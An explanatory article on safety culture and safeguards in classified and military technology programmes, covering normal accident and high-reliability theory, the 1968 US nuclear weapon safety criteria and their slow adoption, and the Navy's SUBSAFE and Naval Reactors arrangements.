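# Safety culture and safeguards in classified and military-led technology programmes

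## How secret and military programmes differ from civilian industry

Armed forces and secret state agencies operate some of the most hazardous technology, including nuclear weapons, submarine reactors, combat aircraft, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and, more recently, advanced AI systems. Civilian industries operate comparable technology, but outside bodies can demand evidence from them, publish findings and order a shutdown. Military and secret programmes usually answer to fewer such bodies. Safety researchers still disagree about whether this makes them more dangerous, partly because secrecy hides much of the evidence and partly because armed forces have safeguards that many civilian firms lack, such as constant training and strict procedure.

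### Classification, compartments and the chain of command

Classification legally restricts information to approved people. In the United States, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules and sorts information by the harm a leak could do to national security: "Confidential" for damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. By law, the details of a classified programme may go only to people with a security clearance, which is an official finding that they are fit to see such material. They must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, and officials must determine that they need the specific information for a lawful government task. This last requirement, called "need to know", limits cleared engineers to the secrets of their own jobs.

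A compartment is a separately guarded body of secrets, closed even to cleared people who are not on its access list. The American version is the special access programme. Only a few senior officials, including the heads of some civilian departments, may create one, and the number of people with access must be "reasonably small". The Information Security Oversight Office enforces the secrecy rules across government, but a department head can restrict access to the office's director and one colleague, or in extreme cases to the director alone. The office looks for breaches of the secrecy rules, not for engineering hazards.

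The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. But it also lets them classify the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems and installations, and a design flaw that could cause an accident is often a weakness that an enemy could use. An official can therefore keep a hazard secret in good faith. An emergency clause allows disclosure to uncleared people when there is an imminent threat to life, but it is less useful when someone has noticed a hazard that is not yet an emergency. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reports that the US defence department is looking for easier ways to manage a rising volume of classified material.

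Apart from any secrecy, military programmes differ from civilian industry in their chain of command, the line of superiors through which orders pass down and reports pass up. Large companies have something similar, but Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, found that American aircraft carriers had "means to enforce authority far beyond those of any civilian organization". Any such chain creates a difficulty for safety, because the superior who hears of a hazard is often also responsible for delivering the mission that the hazard would delay.

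### Who checks a civilian reactor or airliner

The operator of a civilian reactor has to persuade a regulator that the reactor is safe before starting it. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a burden of proof on the developer. It gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures, under which a reactor design must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. *Safety Culture* (1991), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, says a regulator needs staff, money, legal powers and freedom from "undue interference". One of its questions is whether the regulator routinely publishes reports on important safety problems.

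Civilian industry also faces scrutiny from groups other than the regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American airliner crashes and plays no part in licensing airlines or aircraft. Insurers inspect plants because they pay for the losses. Courts let injured people demand documents and compensation. Reporters and campaigners can change how the public understands accidents, as Ralph Nader did in 1965 with car crashes, which the industry had blamed on reckless drivers. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recall that case in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters.

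Each of these civilian checks can fail. *Accidents, Normal*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe shortly before it released toxic gas. The inspectors later called it an accident waiting to happen. Perrow also describes a large reinsurer that cut its property inspectors after finding it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by assessing risks. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing suppressed safety work on a new subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 airliner under business pressure, and argued to regulators that the subsystem's performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The civilian arrangement is strong because it has several checks with different motives, so an insurer, a plaintiff's lawyer or a journalist may catch a fault that a regulator misses.

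A secret military programme has few of the outside checks on safety that civilian industry has. The state generally bears its own losses, so no insurer examines the programme's safety. Reporters cannot see the work. American service members generally cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service, and the government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. Accident investigators commonly belong to the service that had the accident. Regulation varies most from programme to programme. One may have a strong internal safety office, another an outside board with security clearance that can only advise, and a third no meaningful regulation.

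### Three conditions that need not go together

A programme can be military, secret or self-regulated (meaning that the body running a hazardous activity also sets and enforces its safety rules) without being the other two. A nuclear weapons programme may well be all three. Discussions of this subject often conflate these conditions.

The US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, is military, but it publishes much of its research in ordinary journals, and a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), oversees its work with the most dangerous pathogens. In 2019 the CDC ordered that work to stop. The uranium enrichment plant at Eunice, New Mexico, involves secrecy without military control. A commercial company owns it and the design of its centrifuges is classified, yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the plant and inspects it, using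 inspectors with security clearances. NASA, a civilian agency that worked mostly in public view, regulated itself on the space shuttle. It wrote the shuttle's safety rules and decided when to launch. The hearings after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 were televised, but as Kroll and colleagues point out, some people in NASA's scattered teams and contractors had known of the faulty seal beforehand. No outside authority had the power to stop the launch.

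Secrecy, self-regulation and military command call for different remedies. Secrecy shuts out the press and most independent experts, but cleared inspectors can partly replace them, as they do at Eunice. Under self-regulation, nobody outside the programme can veto its decisions, and publishing more information would not change that. Military command makes it harder for juniors to contradict their seniors, a problem an organisation can work on without declassifying anything.

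### Safety culture

Whatever checks a programme has, its safety depends heavily on the people inside it. Their shared habits and priorities, which decide how much attention the organisation gives to hazards, are usually called its safety culture. The International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers introduced the term in 1986, in their report on the Chernobyl reactor accident, and found over the next few years that it was widely used but not clearly defined. In 1991 they defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" through which nuclear plant safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". A later version, in the IAEA's *Safety culture*, replaces nuclear plant safety with "protection and safety issues" to cover other work with radiation too.

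The definition covers the framework that managers set up and the way staff respond to it. The advisers want staff to have a questioning attitude, take a rigorous and prudent approach, and communicate. They expected all organisations to respond, "But this is what we do already", so they looked for visible signs of the underlying attitudes and listed well over a hundred questions that an assessor might ask.

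The better questions for an assessor to ask are hard to answer with a slogan. They include how often production demands interrupt scheduled training, and whether anyone can name a manager whose promotion depended on their attitude to safety. Others are whether operators can list recent breaches of the plant's operating limits and explain what has changed since, and whether junior staff can take a worry straight to the plant manager and know that they can. The assessor also looks at the repair backlog, overtime hours and how long safety equipment has been out of service. The IAEA report warns against using all this as a yes-or-no checklist, since people can carry out good procedures mechanically.

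Most of these questions apply equally well to secret programmes. A cleared assessor can count overdue repairs on a submarine, for example. Others presuppose some openness, such as whether managers know how their plant compares with others in the country and the world, whether researchers publish in refereed journals, and how freely safety information passes to other countries. A secret programme will score badly on those however careful its staff are. Its lack of openness is still a real loss, because comparison with outsiders is one of the few ways to notice that a local habit is odd. The list is the agreed opinion of about fourteen nuclear experts. They did not derive it from accident statistics, and a good score does not translate into a probability of disaster.

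### Normal accident theory

Perrow doubts that attitudes can be enough. He developed normal accident theory from the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to the theory, systems that meet two conditions will eventually fail whatever their managers do.

Perrow classes nuclear plants and weapon systems as both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot directly see, because components share connections, feed back into each other or report their state only through indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense, but an assembly line is not, because a fault in the middle stays there. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow immediately in a fixed order, there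 is only one way to do the job, and there is little slack in time, supplies or people. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures can combine in a way that baffles the operators and then spread before anyone has worked out what is happening.

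Three Mile Island is his model case. Four failures coincided there. Three had happened before, and the staff could have handled any one of the four on its own. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

In Perrow's theory, tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, but complexity requires local control, because only the people next to the machinery can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. Perrow sees no clean way to have both, and finds that risky systems tend to err towards central control. A military chain of command has the same tendency. Secrecy compartments may then remove the one advantage of central control, if nobody at the top has access to every part of the programme.

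The theory covers less than its reputation suggests, though. Perrow separates system accidents, which are rare and inevitable, from the far more numerous accidents in which a component fails or someone makes a mistake. He counts Challenger, Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India as avoidable. Kroll and colleagues go further, arguing that in most famous disasters people knew of the hazard and did not act. The two accounts hardly conflict on those cases.

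### High-reliability theory

The rival view, high-reliability theory, holds that well-run organisations can operate hazardous technology for long periods almost without accidents. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin began studying why some dangerous organisations have so few accidents at Berkeley in 1984, and La Porte, a former Marine pilot, got the team aboard two US Navy aircraft carriers. They also studied air traffic control and a Californian electricity grid.

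Rochlin and colleagues saw the carriers' steep hierarchy flatten when aircraft were flying, so that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could halt operations. That looks like an answer to Perrow's dilemma, since a crew that was centralised on paper became decentralised during flight operations. They also saw deliberate duplication. For each landing, four arresting-gear engines, which brake the aircraft through cables, must be set for its weight and speed, and as many as a dozen people might be listening for a wrong setting. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had handled 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded error that lost an aircraft.

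The psychologist Karl Weick and two co-authors later reduced the findings to five habits, which *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises. Reliable organisations treat a quiet period as a sign that they are missing something. They consider several interpretations of an odd event before settling on one, keep a small group constantly aware of what the system is doing, and rehearse improvisation. They also put expertise above rank, so that anyone can raise an alarm and everyone learns of near misses.

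The evidence has limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. Errors that the crew corrected in time went unrecorded, so the million settings are weak evidence of how often the backup was needed. When the Navy cut one ship's training period by two weeks to save money, the risks rose visibly, and the researchers called the service a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that it is not ready. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original studies looked at subunits, such as flight operations, which may not resemble the wider organisation. The habit also does not seem to be permanent. APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, attributes the collision of the submarine USS Greeneville with a Japanese fishing boat partly to crew members who did not question their commanding officer, and judges that the culture aboard went from high to low reliability within hours.

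### What each theory predicts for a disciplined, secretive organisation

Normal accident theory predicts that discipline will reduce ordinary mistakes but not system accidents. These arise when parts interact in unexpected ways, and drills prepare people only for failures that someone has imagined. Secrecy should make things worse, because fewer people can see how the parts interact and a closed group can more easily draw the lesson that suits it from an accident. On this view, a long record without accidents is weak evidence that a programme is safe.

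High-reliability theory is more favourable to discipline than normal accident theory, but its prediction for secret programmes is less clear. According to the theory, training, redundancy and shared goals should keep accidents very rare. It also recommends circulating reports widely, so that they reach people who understand a problem but whom nobody thought to ask. Need-to-know rules restrict that circulation and reduce the number of competing interpretations. The aircraft carriers studied in high-reliability research were military and largely self-regulated, but civilian academics could follow two ships under four captains and publish what they saw. The carriers are good evidence that a hierarchy can be reliable, but provide little evidence about programmes that no outsider may enter. The political scientist Scott Sagan later tested both theories on near misses with American nuclear weapons.

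*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, argues that both theories also overlook how armed forces buy and develop software. If operators first get a say at final testing, when it is too late to change the design, they inherit confusing screens and hidden faults that good conduct on duty cannot remove.

Even Perrow counts most accidents as preventable, so the practical work is worth doing under either theory. The tasks roughly follow the life of a programme. Someone has to set a safety requirement and keep decisions about it away from whoever controls the schedule. The programme has to decide who may learn of a hazard, and get errors and near misses reported up the chain of command. After an accident, someone must investigate and decide how much of the cause to publish. Outside inspectors need access. Anyone assessing whether these measures have worked must rely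 on an incomplete accident record. A government that develops its most capable AI models in secret faces the same tasks.

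## Setting a safety requirement: accidental detonation of nuclear weapons

The United States had nuclear weapons for more than twenty years before its officials agreed, in 1968, how small the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had to be. Within about two years, engineers had worked out how to meet that requirement, but by 1990 only about half of the country's nuclear weapons had the necessary parts.

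### Always and never

A nuclear weapon has to detonate whenever the president orders it and never otherwise. Weapon engineers call this the always/never problem. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the two demands conflict because any switch that blocks an accidental detonation could also stick and make the weapon a dud in wartime. Weaver works at Sandia National Laboratories, the government laboratory that designs the electrical and safety parts of American weapons.

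The armed services tended to put reliability ahead of safety. They would have to rely on the weapons in a war, and the existing designs seemed safe enough because no accident had caused a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s Sandia proposed adding environmental sensing devices, switches that close only when they sense conditions such as a missile's acceleration. The Army objected that another switch would make its warheads less reliable. Sandia's staff called the devices "goofproofers", which did not help their case. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, Air Force officers retorted that they had no "goof off" personnel.

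Designers also began specialist work on reliability earlier than on safety. Stevens (2001), an engineer who later ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that the makers of the first bombs aimed for less than one dud in 50,000 uses, because the country had nuclear material for only a few weapons. Sandia had a specialist reliability group from 1951 but no department for designing safety into weapons until 1968.

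At first, crews made an accidental nuclear explosion very unlikely by leaving the weapon incomplete or unarmed until they were in the air. *Comparison of radiation safety and nuclear explosive safety disciplines* (1999) recounts that Captain William Parsons armed the Hiroshima bomb after take-off because four bombers had crashed and burned on leaving the same island the night before. Many later bombs had a removable capsule of nuclear material that the crew inserted on the way to the target. In the late 1950s designers moved to the "sealed pit", which puts the nuclear material permanently inside a shell of high explosive. Sealed-pit weapons were quicker to use and suited missiles, but only switches now kept a firing current away from the explosive, so safety depended on how likely those switches were to fail.

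### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two four-megaton sealed-pit bombs fell out. One bomb's parachute failed to open, and the bomb broke apart on impact. The other's parachute opened, and that bomb went through the normal arming sequence as it fell, much as if the crew had released it over a target. It did not detonate because one switch was in the "safe" position.

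In 1969 Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reassessed the crash in a secret memo. He counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb and found that the break-up and the fall had damaged or activated three of them. The fourth was a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", and he knew of several flights on which shorted wires or human error had left such a switch armed. Sandia's reports from February 1961, which the National Security Archive published in fuller form in 2022, match his account of the switch.

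At Goldsboro, a single event defeated several safeguards that had seemed separate, because a mechanism that responds to a fall does so in a crash as well as in an attack. The bomb's spare safeguard worked, but Jones's more pessimistic reading of the accident is more convincing than calling it a success.

### Palomares and Thule

In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain. The high explosive in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium, a radioactive metal that can cause cancer when people inhale it. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation back to the United States. They took until April to recover another bomb from the sea. Two years later a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland. Its four bombs burned, and clean-up crews removed about 237,000 cubic feet of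 contaminated ice, snow, water and wreckage. The day after the crash, the United States ended its airborne alert, which had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times.

Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but both strengthened an argument at Sandia that managers had tried to contain. Tom Brumleve, a staff engineer, had written a memo, "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", which pointed out that the laboratory assigned many more people to reliability than to safety. Managers recalled it and kept a single copy on file. Stevens, who reviewed the memo at the time, thought it was unfair and useful to Sandia's rivals, but he credits it with starting a real debate.

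In February 1968, a month after Thule, Sandia's vice-president for weapon development, Jack Howard, held what Stevens believes was the laboratory's first management review of nuclear safety. Howard had led the Pentagon's part in the Palomares recovery. Brumleve was the only ordinary staff member present. Later that year Howard gave Stevens a department with about half a dozen technical staff to look for a new approach to weapon design.

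### The 1968 criteria

Officials had been looking for an acceptable probability of accidental detonation since the 1950s. Weaver writes that defence department analysts assumed the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. They recommended a limit of one in 100,000 per year for the accidental explosion of a hydrogen bomb, and one in 125 for the less powerful atomic bomb. A second study estimated that, with weapons loaded on aircraft, the chance of a hydrogen bomb going off was one in five per decade.

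By the mid-1960s a typical requirement allowed a one-in-a-million chance of accidental detonation without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, through which the defence department passed its requirements to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. He worried about how the figure would look if it applied to each weapon separately, because with about 10,000 weapons the national risk would be one in 100, which no politician could defend.

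Sandia's engineers had meant the limit of one in a million to apply to each weapon in each accident. Walske consulted four of them, including Brumleve, and kept that limit for accidents, but added a limit of one in a billion for each weapon over its lifetime in everyday conditions. Multiplied by the number of weapons, the new limit gave a national risk of one in 100,000 over the weapons' lifetimes, which seemed acceptable. This total excludes accidents, each of which could add a risk of up to one in a million for every weapon involved.

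The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints most of the rules that Walske issued in March and April 1968. Stevens gives the rule for warheads in flight.

| Situation | Highest permitted probability of a nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before the first arming signal or launch | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per weapon lifetime |
| Accident or other abnormal conditions, before the first arming signal or launch | 1 in 1,000,000 per weapon in each exposure or accident |
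| After launch, before the final arming signal (missile warheads) | 1 in 10,000 |
| High explosive detonates at any one point | 1 in 1,000,000 of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT |

The first three limits cover detonations caused by faulty components, without an arming signal. "Normal" conditions are those in which the weapon must remain fully reliable. In "abnormal" conditions, such as a fire or a crash, it no longer has to work. This exemption from "always" is important because it lets designers build a weapon that breaks permanently when it burns.

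The last rule in the table defines one-point safety. If an accident sets off the high explosive, the detonation will probably start at a single spot, and the nuclear material should then produce almost no yield. The limit of four pounds of TNT is about one two-billionth of the yield of one Goldsboro bomb. Before 1968, designers could meet the one-in-a-million probability limit by multiplying two probabilities. If a detonation at the worst spot had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a nuclear yield, and an accident had a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a detonation there, the product was one in a million. Walske's wording applies the limit to every point, including the worst, so designers can no longer count the low chance of a detonation starting there. The nuclear design must also provide the protection without a separate safing device.

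### Designing parts that fail predictably

Stevens's department found that it could not calculate whether existing weapons met these limits. As a trial, the staff ran a computer analysis of an imaginary electric stove with switches like those of an early weapon. The stove had far too many possible failure paths to check. Military contractors were claiming accident probabilities with ten or more zeros after the decimal point, but Stevens saw no data to support them.

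Fire tests were more instructive. When plastic insulation gets hot enough, it chars and begins to conduct, so current can pass between circuits that the drawings show as separate. In another test, a very high current created unintended paths across a circuit board from a new weapon, the W72. Sandia urged the government to halt production and recall the few units already delivered, and engineers then fitted fuses.

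The staff therefore stopped trying to predict everything a damaged weapon might do and looked instead for a few parts whose behaviour in an accident they could predict from basic physics. By mid-1969 they had the idea that became Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

The exclusion region is a closed barrier that keeps stray electricity away from the parts that can fire the weapon. Genuine arming signals enter through two strong links, tough switches that stay open unless they receive a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. One needs a coded pattern from the crew, and the weapon does not store the code. The other responds to physical motion that matches the weapon's proper flight path. Many older switches had a small motor that ran on 28 volts from the aircraft, so a loose wire could arm them.

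The weak link is a part the weapon needs in order to fire, such as a capacitor. Heat destroys it well before the strong links fail. Designers put it in the same surroundings as the strong links so that the same fire reaches both.

Insensitive high explosive mainly guards against scattering plutonium. Conventional explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles per hour, while the insensitive kind needs 1,200 to 1,300. Insensitive explosive holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it.

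### What happens in a fire

If a bomber burns on a runway with a modern bomb aboard, and current from damaged wiring reaches the outside of the bomb, the exclusion barrier blocks it. The strong links stay open because the current does not match the signals required to close them. Wolfgang (2012) works through a similar case, a fuel fire combined with a fallen power line, in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*.

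As the fire continues, heat spreads inwards. The barrier and the strong links eventually soften and may let current through, but by then the weak link has melted, so the weapon cannot fire. Wolfgang compares this "thermal race" to one between an ice cream bar and a steel padlock.

The insensitive explosive may burn but is unlikely to detonate. Conventional explosive could well detonate, contaminating roughly 100 square kilometres downwind, compared with about one square kilometre after a fire alone. If it does detonate, the one-point safety of the nuclear design prevents a significant nuclear yield.

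The one-in-a-million figure comes from multiplying the failure rates of two strong links, each of which tests suggested would fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000. This is valid only if the links fail independently, and Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as designs grow more complex. Nobody can confirm the figure directly either. Wolfgang estimates that testing a single part to one in a million would take tens or hundreds of thousands of copies, far more than the weapons would ever use. The requirement was still useful because it ruled out any design that relied on one ordinary switch.

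### Twenty years of delay

Walske expected the new standards to add nothing to the time or cost of developing weapons. Sandia briefed the defence department on the strong and weak links in 1970. The first bomb to have them, a version of the B61, entered service in 1977, and older weapons went without them for much longer.

Some of the resistance came from Sandia itself. In February 1974 engineers proposed to Sandia's top managers that older bombs carried by aircraft be fitted with the new parts. Two vice-presidents objected that this would imply Sandia had made mistakes, and that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway. Another vice-president, Glenn Fowler, took the proposal to Washington and put it in writing in November. Fowler wanted the government to retire or refit seven types of weapon and replace four more. Until then, he wanted bombers to stand on quick-reaction alert with these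 weapons only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

Stevens describes the response as mostly delay, in the form of detailed safety studies. Two senior officials reacted angrily when Sandia showed them its burned circuit boards. One of them, Donald Cotter, had been a manager at Sandia and had recalled a version of Brumleve's memo.

Stevens took part in these disputes and has grievances about them, but outside reviewers also complained about the delay. A presidential task group in 1985 found it "distressing" that officials had known of technical improvements in 1973 but had not begun modifying weapons until 1984. A review for the energy department in 1988 concluded that attention to safety had waned.

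The most contentious weapon was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried on alert bombers without the new protection. People had warned since 1974 that a fire during an engine-start drill could scatter its plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. In 1989 Sandia's president wrote to an energy department official about the remaining safety problems and received no answer. The defence department then insisted on a calculated probability, although energy department experts had long argued that the missile's behaviour in an accident was too unpredictable to calculate. When the study appeared in July 1990, its figures supported the safety complaint. By then the laboratories' directors had testified to Congress, the *Washington Post* had reported the dispute, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had taken the missiles off the alert bombers.

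Congress also asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, to review the whole arsenal. The Drell panel, whose report the House Armed Services Committee published in December 1990, found that 52% of weapons had the strong and weak links and 25% had insensitive explosive. It saw "no technical reasons" to delay fitting the links to every weapon, or fitting insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits to those carried by aircraft. Officials had put money first into producing new weapons, and had kept old ones in the meantime because they expected replacements. New three-dimensional computer models had also shown that, for some warheads, an unintended nuclear detonation was more likely than designers had believed.

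According to the panel, the Navy thought that using insensitive explosive in the Trident II submarine missile's warheads would mean carrying seven warheads per missile instead of eight, giving up perhaps a tenth of the range or accepting somewhat smaller yields. In 1983 officials chose conventional explosive, judging that the isolation of submarines made the extra safety almost insignificant. Drell and colleagues doubted that anyone had the data to know this.

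They proposed a "red team" for each weapon, made up of people outside its design team, to search for overlooked dangers. In a dispute, the burden of proof would fall on those who said the weapon was safe. They also wanted the energy department to chair the joint weapons council on safety matters, because two of the council's three members came from the defence department.

Sandia and the Drell panel disagreed about what a safety limit is for. One Sandia principle, according to Stevens, was that once a weapon met the limit, designers should get no credit for making it safer and should compete on cost, size and weight. The panel wanted laboratories to design the safest warhead physically possible first and weigh the military penalties afterwards. A fixed limit is easier to design to, and the panel accepted that the 1968 figures were demanding. The larger fault was that nobody had set a date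 by which old weapons had to meet those figures or leave service.

### What 32 accidents can show

The official American count, which some researchers dispute, is 32 serious nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had involved one weapon that just met the 1968 limit, a one-in-a-million chance of detonation per accident, the chance of a nuclear detonation over the whole period would have been about 32 in a million, or one in 31,000. Some accidents involved several weapons, but even with four in every accident the chance would have been about one in 7,800.

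There were no nuclear detonations, which is consistent with the limit but is very weak evidence that the weapons met it. If the true risk had been one in 100 per accident, ten thousand times the limit, the chance of no detonation in 32 accidents would still have been about 72%.

The calculation is even less informative about the weapons involved in the accidents. Most of them predated the standard, and the first bomb with strong and weak links entered service only three years before the list ends. Several accidents in the 1950s involved bombs without a nuclear capsule, which could not have produced a nuclear explosion, so these accidents provide no evidence about the safety of sealed-pit designs. At Goldsboro, the risk depended on one switch. If that switch had even a one-in-1,000 chance of being armed (an illustrative figure), the probability of a nuclear explosion from that bomb alone was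 about thirty times the total the calculation gives for all 32 accidents.

### How civilian standards differ

Civilian industry draws its safety standards from more sources than nuclear weapons programmes do. *A comparison of commercial/industry and nuclear weapons safety concepts* (Bennett, 1996) finds that private standards in the United States tend to focus on product reliability, and government standards on human factors, meaning how people use the product. Weapon safety depends on federal requirements, agreements between the defence and energy departments, and passive features inside the weapon. Civilian examples in a presentation by Sandia National Laboratories include the fire and impact tests that federal regulations prescribe for containers of radioactive material, and the tests that commercial products can undergo for a UL listing, a private safety certification.

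Anyone can read such a rule and repeat the test. But a product may pass every test and then have an accident that the rule-makers did not imagine. According to *A thematic approach to system safety*, Sandia developed its own method because standard engineering practice did not give enough assurance for weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Civilian designers could learn from the weapons programme on this point.

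The civilian system has stronger oversight because a regulator can refuse a licence. For nuclear weapons, Walske, who represented the customer, settled the limits with the engineers who would have to meet them. The departments that built and operated the weapons then judged whether each weapon complied, and could keep one in service even if it did not. Outsiders had little chance to object. Walske's letter was classified at first, and Stevens calls the Drell panel's report, published 22 years after the letter, the first broad account of the safety process that the public could easily obtain.

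## Separating safety decisions from the schedule: submarines, reactors and aircraft

The officials who decided how long old nuclear weapons could fail to meet safety limits also had to keep the armed forces supplied with weapons. The US Navy separates these duties on its submarines. Programme managers are responsible for cost and delivery, while a separate office, called the technical authority, is responsible for the safety requirements and is the only one that may waive them. The Navy began developing this arrangement after a submarine sank with 129 people aboard, and investigators of accidents elsewhere have cited it as a model.

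### The loss of USS Thresher

Thresher was the first of a new class of fast, deep-diving nuclear submarines. It sank on 10 April 1963 during a test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing 112 naval personnel and 17 civilians. Sullivan (2003), who headed the office with the final say on submarine safety requirements, gave Congress the Navy's reconstruction of the sinking in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*.

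The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on the understanding that the checks would not delay the vessel. About 20 of these, or 14%, were substandard. If the rest were no better, Thresher had more than 400 substandard joints. It went to sea with about 95% of the 3,000 joints unchecked by the new method.

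The Navy believes at least one joint gave way and flooded the engine room. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the flooding. As a last resort, they tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air lines probably froze and blocked the flow.

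Sullivan stresses that nobody knows the exact cause. Bruce Rule, a former naval acoustics analyst, has argued from recordings of the sinking that an electrical failure came first and that the pipes held. Even if he is right, the yard had found a worrying defect rate, and nothing made the submarine's release depend on it.

### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive, and in June 1963 it created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. The programme aims to keep water out and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Sullivan says it deliberately leaves fire, weapons and the reactor to other offices and does not cover mission success. Navy engineers map every structure, system and component that these two aims depend on. The strict rules apply to everything inside this "SUBSAFE boundary".

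The central rule is that the Navy will not certify work without objective quality evidence, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". This evidence consists of recorded measurements or tests showing that a part or a job meets its requirement. For a welded pipe, it might include the weld form, the results of a non-destructive test and a pressure test, and the signature of the worker who vouches for the job. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. The rule reverses the practice on Thresher, where unchecked joints counted as good.

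The shipyard collects the evidence for certification as it works, and independent reviewers examine it. The yard and the government office that supervises it each formally declare that the work complies. Auditors inspect a sample of the installed equipment and its records. The programme manager then presents the whole package to a senior certifying official, with the technical authority and the SUBSAFE office present. Any of them can halt the process until a problem is resolved, and the official must discuss any dissent before approving. This approval allows only sea trials, and the submarine must pass a second review after them before it can begin unrestricted operations.

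The submarine must then stay certified. Anyone who opens a certified system for repair must restore it to its certified condition, and the people who authorise, perform and certify the repair all sign for it by name. The Navy also tracks periodic inspections of critical equipment so that crews and yards do not miss them. Separate audits examine the organisations that do the work, including contractors, the fleet and Navy headquarters.

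Programme managers may not waive requirements themselves. They choose among options that the technical authority has already found acceptable, or ask it for a waiver. The authority consists of named engineers who each hold a formal warrant for a particular subject and are personally accountable for their decisions. Sullivan says they treat waivers as exceptions.

Safety decisions are only partly separate from the schedule. If the engineers and a programme manager cannot agree, the dispute goes to the head of Naval Sea Systems Command, which designs and buys the Navy's ships, or to an assistant secretary of the Navy. Those officials are responsible for delivery as well as safety. The official who certifies a new submarine also runs the office that acquires submarines. Still, a programme manager under pressure cannot settle a dispute alone, because the engineers must agree or take their objection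 higher.

SUBSAFE has weakened once before. In 1984 the Navy ordered an evaluation of the programme, and the following year, 22 years after the loss of Thresher, it set up an independent office to strengthen the audits. The auditors found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and several certified components failed. A senior review group concluded that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat the standards as goals. No certified submarine had sunk, so the loss record would not have revealed the problem. An assessor should ask for each year's audit findings and number of waivers, and look for a gradual decline in standards.

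In 2003 Sullivan also worried about staffing. After downsizing, his command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 but had only 300 more overall, and he doubted that it could keep supervising construction and maintenance properly. A technical authority with too few engineers has to accept what the programme manager's engineers tell it. The number of specialists it employs, and how many are close to retirement, may therefore be a better guide to its independence than its place on the organisation chart.

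The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. By 2003 it had lost only one more, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Submarines also changed in many other ways over that period, so SUBSAFE cannot explain all of the improvement.

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, a joint organisation of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the reactor. Hyman Rickover, then a naval captain, founded it in 1948 and directed it for almost 34 years. *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* (Bowman, 2003) describes the organisation under Bowman's directorship. It was responsible for naval reactors from research and design to final disposal, and for training the crews. With a headquarters staff of about 380, it oversaw 103 reactors, as many as the American civilian power industry had at the time.

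By law the director serves for eight years, holds the rank of four-star admiral and has authority in both the Navy and the energy department. A director who serves that long will probably still be in the job when a shortcut causes trouble, and so will the staff. Section heads had spent an average of more than 25 years in the programme, and a junior engineer who helps to design a component may later be responsible for keeping it running.

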